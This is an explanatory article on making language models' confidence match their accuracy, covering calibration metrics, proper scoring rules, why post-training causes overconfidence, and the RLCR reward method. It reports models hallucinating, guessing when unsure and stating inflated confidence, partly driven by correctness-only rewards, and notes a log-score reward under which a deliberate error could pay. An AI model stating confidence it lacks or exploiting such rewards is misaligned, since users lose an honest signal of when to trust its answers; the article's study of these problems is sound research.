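# Training and Wrapping Language Models for Calibrated Uncertainty: Proper Scoring Rules, Conformal Prediction and Bayesian Methods

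## What calibration means for a language model and how it is measured

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Statisticians have studied the subject since 1950, when a weather journal published Glenn Brier's method for scoring probability forecasts. Calibration matters for language models because they write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader who cannot judge the content needs another signal of when to trust it.

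In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, $5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and the brief included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. If each statement in the summary had carried a probability, with a low one for the invented testimony, Aarons could have checked those passages against the transcript, handed them to someone who had sat through the trial, or left them out. The probabilities would have helped him choose what to check only if they varied from statement to statement, which they would not if every sentence were marked 95%.

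### How the models are trained

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

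Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward that reflects which answers people prefer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers as based only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of.

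### Three places to read a confidence

A language model already produces a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, its probability is 0.45. Long answers get tiny products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.67. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. These probabilities also apply to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. If a model splits its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", each figure understates the probability of the shared answer. Damani and colleagues observe that a model that reasons before answering usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens that follow.

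Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes when prompted for one. It works with any model that takes text, and it is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude the written number was typically better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities, which they estimated by repeated sampling. But the written number is itself generated text, and models tend to repeat a few values. When Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

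The remaining signal is agreement among repeated samples. A model draws its tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. If seven samples out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. The disagreement shows that it was guessing. In longer answers, the wording changes from sample to sample even where the meaning stays the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how much the samples vary in meaning, which it calls semantic entropy.

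Comparing repeated samples is meant to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. An error that the model repeats every time looks like certainty. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three extra samples for each of 99 trivia questions. All three matched the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These counts are small, but they show that a misconception can persist across samples.

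A model's stated confidence and token confidence often differ for the same answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-choice exam, and found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence. Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probabilities after different prompts. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 model-dataset combinations, this change alone reversed which signal looked better calibrated.

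A model's stated confidence can conflict with its behavior. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked small Qwen models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Separately, they offered the models a bet that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the confidence signal and the prompt.

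### Calibration and the expected calibration error

The formal definition is

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

for every value q that the model uses. It describes a whole population of answers. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated, and a model may satisfy the equation on one set of questions and break it on another.

Checking it takes a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

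ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only two confidence values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.09. The lower group is perfectly calibrated, so the whole error comes from the answers given with 0.9 confidence, of which only 75% were correct. Where a single badly calibrated bin could do serious harm, the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin (0.15 here).

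Because the formula takes absolute values, it does not show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. This model is overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions. It still had the best Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome), although it was not the most accurate model in the test.

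### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The model in the table got 69 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.69, its ECE would have been zero. It would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the same example with a model whose confidence is always 0.7.

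The constant model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The standard measure of how well confidence separates the two is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 69 right and 31 wrong answers in the example form 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them, and the two tie in 1,059, so the AUROC is 0.58. The constant model ties on every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance level. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would make the calibration much worse without changing the AUROC.

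A language model can rank problems usefully by how likely it is to solve them and still be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then try to settle them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only nine (0.103), and the ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was still 0.714. The model settled 24% of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher and 7% of the rest, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to follow the ranking and ignore the percentages. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and the sample includes no problems that the model rated below 0.5.

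Two confidence measures with nearly equal ECEs can also differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a correctness-only reward on questions that need facts from more than one paragraph. The model's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72.

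Ghosh and colleagues found a case where ECE favored the confidence signal that was less useful to users. They compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, after fitting each signal to each model and question set. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had a better Brier score and twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

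Agreement among samples is not always a safe sign that an answer is correct. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in all fifteen further samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 on errors that vary between samples. It also cites a measurement by Ding on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

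### Where the ECE misleads

Calibration is defined at each exact confidence value, but a test seldom has enough answers at any one value to measure accuracy there. Binning addresses this by grouping answers with similar confidence, but it lets errors within a bin cancel. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 0.81 confidence, of which 89 are right, and another 100 at 0.89, of which 81 are right. Both groups are off by 0.08, and the more confident group is less accurate. With ten equal bins, both groups are in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty, the groups are in separate bins and the ECE is 0.08.

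The number of bins also affects real comparisons between methods. Ghosh and colleagues also used a small classifier to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. With ten bins, the classifier's ECE was 0.034, close to the 0.033 for stated confidence, but with fifteen bins the figures were 0.050 and 0.037. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts one remedy, which is to raise the number of bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. This cannot help much when a model writes only three or four different numbers and leaves most bins empty.

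*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence can produce a low ECE on an easy task. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always writes 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02. Choices made before binning can also affect the ECE more than the choice of bins. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that changing how token probabilities were normalised on multiple-choice questions moved the ECE by 0.149 on average, more than the entire error in the worked example. An ECE is therefore of little use without an AUROC or a Brier score and an account of how the confidence was obtained. Developers rarely publish even the ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

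### Missing knowledge and chance

A language model's uncertainty can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, which a document could supply. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so no amount of reading will improve on a probability of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also classify uncertainty about ambiguous questions as aleatoric, because when a question has several valid answers, more information would not reduce them to one.

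The same probability can express either randomness or missing knowledge. A model might give 0.5 to heads on a coin toss and to one of two birthdays it half remembers. Expected calibration error (ECE) would treat the two alike, but the user should respond to them differently. For the birthday, the sensible course is to search for the answer or train the model further, whereas for the coin it is to accept the odds or decline to predict.

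Researchers have proposed three kinds of methods for getting confidence that a user can rely on. The first trains the model with a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and uses held-out labelled examples to set a threshold for which answers to return, so that the answers returned include a correct one at a chosen rate. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many versions of the model, weighting each by how plausible its parameters are given the training data.

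## Why pretraining tends to produce calibration and later training undoes it

Base models are often well calibrated because pretraining optimises a proper scoring rule. Later training usually optimises something else, such as human preference or the number of correct answers, and calibration tends to get worse.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution that generates the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

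Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reported probability q affects the expected Brier score only through the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise. Lower Brier scores are better, so only reporting p gives the best expected score.

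The log score is ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of that expression is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score has a single peak at q = p. The log score is therefore strictly proper too.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on whether the reported probability q counts as a "yes" or a "no", so if the true probability p is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected accuracy of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 is one of the best options, but 0.51 and 0.99 do equally well. Some natural-looking rules are not even proper. If the score is one minus the distance between the report and the outcome (0 or 1), the expected score at p = 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1.

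Expected scores when the true probability is 0.7:

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score | Accuracy | One minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

### The three parts of the Brier score

If one groups answers by their stated confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

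Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the size of the group. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the weighted average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the confidence levels separate easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the confidences.

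For the worked example in the previous section, where overall accuracy was 0.69, the terms are:

- Reliability: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.75)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.0135
- Resolution: 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.69)² = 0.0054
- Uncertainty: 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139

The Brier score is 0.2220. A model that always reported 0.69 would have no reliability error and no resolution, and would score slightly better, at 0.2139. But if the original model wrote 0.75 in place of 0.9, its reliability term would be zero and its score would fall to 0.2085. The two confidence levels do carry information, but the overconfidence raised the score by more than that information lowered it.

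Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy because their uncertainty terms differ. The term is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.03 for one that is right 97% of the time.

### Why pretraining uses the log score

Pretraining minimises the negative log score of each next token. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log score of the text is the sum of its token scores. A model that assigned the right probability to every token would therefore also assign the right probability to every text.

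Other strictly proper rules are awkward to use here. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that when there are more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of all the other outcomes, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

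Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each token separately, which limits the outcomes to the vocabulary. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. Models trained with the log score learned fastest and performed best at the end, and those trained with the Brier score came last. But switching from the log score to one of the other rules partway through often helped. On English-to-German translation, switching to the Brier score raised a small model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 27.6 to 28.0. LLaMA-7B scored 29.2 after instruction tuning with the Brier score, compared with 25.4 with the log score.

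These experiments measured text quality, not calibration, but they are still early evidence that scoring rules with the same optimum can have very different effects in training. Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score's larger gradients early in training may explain its early advantage. For example, if a two-outcome forecast gives probability 0.001 to the outcome that occurred, the log score's gradient is about 500 times the Brier score's, when both are taken with respect to the number that the network converts into a probability.

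### When a proper loss gives calibration

Strict propriety guarantees that the true probabilities are the best possible predictions. No real model predicts them exactly, so even the model with the lowest loss of its type can be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve.

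In their example there are two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above it. Logistic regression fits an S-curve, which climbs steadily through the overlap and cannot match these steps, so most of the probabilities it gives there are wrong. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the S-curve has a lower loss.

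They prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. A relabelling replaces each reported probability with another, for example every 0.9 with 0.75, without looking at the question. The result follows from the definition of strict propriety. If outcomes reported at 0.9 happen 90% of the time, no other number would score better for that group. If they happen 75% of the time, 0.75 would score better. In the worked example, this change lowers the loss by 0.0135, which is the whole reliability term.

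Real models are never perfect, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It covers only smooth relabellings and uses the smooth calibration error, which needs no bins. If the best smooth relabelling lowers the squared loss by G, the smooth calibration error is at least G/2 and at most √G. For example, if G is no more than 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

This plausibly explains why base models are calibrated. A relabelling is a simple function that a deep network could compute with a few extra layers, so if one would noticeably reduce the loss, further training should find it. The argument is informal, and it concerns the loss on new data. Older image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly. Their training loss ended up far below their test loss, and they were poorly calibrated. Language models are trained on so much text that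 the two losses stay close.

### Calibration of meanings

Good token probabilities do not obviously give good confidence in an answer that can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

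Almost all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied with a word or a full sentence. Size made little difference, and even some models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

The explanation extends the relabelling argument. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning and is right in only 60% of such cases. It could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer less likely. But it writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the answer exists. It can do this only if it can already estimate how its own answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

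They tested the idea by training small LoRA adapters to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, makes the prediction much harder and broke calibration on these problems. The base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it won by a small margin because many individual attempts went wrong.

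The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Pretraining matches the model's probabilities to what people write. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, the model must give that mistake a high probability to achieve a low log loss.

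### What later training changes

OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, later reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy. The match was clearly worse after post-training with human feedback. This is the background to Tian and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that chat models' written confidence was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

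Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps isolate the cause. They tested the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The base and fine-tuned versions, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Across the wider set of models, post-trained models were typically overconfident.

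A small calculation shows why maximising a reward has this effect. Suppose that, across many questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%. The model gets the best expected log score by giving A a probability of 0.7. If the reward depends only on correctness, sampling with those probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always answering A earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. Token probability and agreement between samples both approach certainty, but accuracy on these questions reaches only 70%.

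A reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on the confidence a model states in its answer, so nothing in training keeps that confidence accurate. Some researchers therefore add a scoring rule to the reward. The correctness-only reward also favors guessing over answering "I don't know", because "I don't know" gets 0 and a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average.

### The argument that evaluation rewards hallucination

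Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, combine an account of these incentives with a theory of where false statements come from. They define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. Their argument has a mathematical part about pretraining and a largely empirical part about how developers test models.

**Pretraining produces errors even from error-free text.** Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random false ones. A language model can classify a statement as valid if it assigns the statement a probability above a threshold. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this test. For facts with no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, no method can do better than chance on dates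 missing from the training data, so a model that supplies such a date will nearly always be wrong.

**Facts seen once show how much is missing.** The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be entirely new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. With probability at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

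where s is the share of facts seen once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with one million. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, rests on the fact that the right answer to an unseen question is independent of everything the model learned. One could choose the person's birthday at random after training finished, and nothing about the model's output would change.

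The term δ, which connects this result to calibration, is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability the training text gives them. If the two differ, multiplying the model's probabilities for all those statements by a constant would lower the log loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly.

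A calibrated model can therefore still hallucinate. A base model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday. When it has to write a date, it picks one at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees the date but not the 1/365 probability the model gave it.

**Most tests give no credit for abstaining.** Later training could teach the model to decline questions it is unsure about, but if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, the scoring guide may rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

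They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

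**Developers select models by these scores.** Without this premise, the conclusion would apply only to tests and not to finished models. Companies feature the same benchmarks in their announcements and model reports, but this is only indirect evidence for the premise. The Mistral comparison suggests that benchmarks are only part of the cause, because preference training can damage calibration whether or not developers use benchmarks to select models.

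### A penalty that sets the threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score of answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p exceeds t. The penalty for an error is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. Giving credit of t for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

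A single threshold reveals much less than a stated probability. With t at 0.75, a model scores no better for distinguishing 0.8 confidence from 0.99. It can also score well without stating any confidence if it abstains on the right questions.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a method for reducing errors in four frontier models on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows accuracy when the question did not mention scoring, and the average score when it included scoring terms equivalent to a penalty of 1.

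| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, penalty 1 | Score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalised errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check also improved scores when the models were not told about the penalty. Even without the check, announcing the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, because the models declined more of the questions they would have got wrong.

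Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helps when the stated penalty is zero. That result is less informative because they replaced the check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers, which is a different technique from abstaining. They did not train any model on the new scores, so the experiment shows that stated penalties would change which methods look good, but not how much hallucination would fall if developers adopted them.

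The paper itself also raises a practical objection. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests that leave the scoring unstated are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstaining also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1842".

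### Frontier models in 2026

The same recent experiment also measured overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, both figures are 90%. SimpleQA's creators selected questions that were hard for earlier GPT models, so these results probably overstate overconfidence in everyday use.

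Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of the few prominent benchmarks to report calibration error. In mid-2025 every listed model had an accuracy below 30%, and most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that is right 20% of the time and nearly always states at least 90% confidence would have an error that large. Those figures are now old, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about open conjectures, described in the previous section, shows that large gaps between confidence and accuracy persist on very hard problems. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was underconfident throughout ConfidenceBench.

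Developers have begun to publish scores that penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a net score that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Net score and calibration error measure different things. A model that answers every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has zero calibration error but the worst possible net score.

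## The case for rewarding a model for an honest probability

A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score for stating the true probability, so adding one to the reward will teach a good enough optimiser to state it.

Training with a scoring rule requires only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, not a "correct" confidence for each question. Earlier methods usually estimated a target confidence first, for example from the agreement among repeated samples, and then fine-tuned the model to write that number. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, point out that the quality of those estimates limits how good the model's confidence can become. If eight of ten samples share a misconception, the target is 0.8, and the model learns to write 0.8 beside a wrong answer, which a scoring rule would penalise every time.

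The argument also depends on the model stating its confidence after its reasoning and answer, because the number can then reflect a missing piece of evidence, a doubtful step or a choice between two methods. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered straight away and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions. A separate model that read only the reasoning gave very similar confidences, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the written reasoning.

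### How RLCR works

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They prompt the model to write four parts in a fixed order, each between its own pair of tags: the reasoning, the final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. A separate format reward encourages the model to include all four.

In one of their examples, the question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the right answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", wrote in its analysis that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography, and gave a confidence of 25%. A model trained with a correctness-only reward also gave a wrong name, Laurence C. Smith, but with a confidence of 100%.

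The reward for an answer with stated confidence q is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the correctness-only reward minus the Brier score.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Raising the stated probability from 0.9 to 1 gains 0.01 if the answer is right and loses 0.19 if it is wrong, so it improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 95%.

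During training, the model writes 32 responses to each question. The algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for that question and makes those that score above it more probable. On a single question, an answer is either right or wrong, so the reward pushes the model's confidence in it towards 1 or 0. The model learns intermediate values by training on many questions that it cannot tell apart. If its answers to such questions are right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives the highest average reward.

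### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy under their two-term reward does not sacrifice one term for the other. A reward with two terms might otherwise lead a model to do so, for example by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. As the previous section showed, its expected Brier score at stated confidence q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

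p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right also has the highest expected reward. If answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance, honest confidence gives an expected reward of 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B.

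The average reward also rises if the model uses information from its own reasoning to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose 70% of its answers are right. Writing 0.7 every time earns 0.49 on average. If the model can identify one half of the answers as 90% likely to be right and the other half as 50% likely, and writes those probabilities, it earns (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. In the previous section's terms, the average reward is the square of the accuracy, plus resolution, minus reliability.

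The proof also covers other scoring rules if, at every honest confidence p, the bonus for a right answer is at least the rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one. With the Brier score, that difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. With the log score, the difference grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is always enough, and a deliberate error can earn a higher reward than an honest attempt.

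RLCR still rewards guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, stated at 5%, earns 0.0025 on average, slightly more than the zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong, stated at 0%. But the model now earns the most by giving such a guess a low probability. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and only experiments can show whether training gets close to it.

### Training with missing evidence

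Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the needed ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model could therefore answer many of the questions only from memory or by guessing.

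An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. In one example that lacked the paragraphs needed to answer the question, the RLCR model gave the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality as "French", with a confidence of 0.4. The reference was "Lithuanian-born French", so an exact-match grader would reject the answer. Strictly speaking, the model learns to state the probability that the grader will accept its answer.

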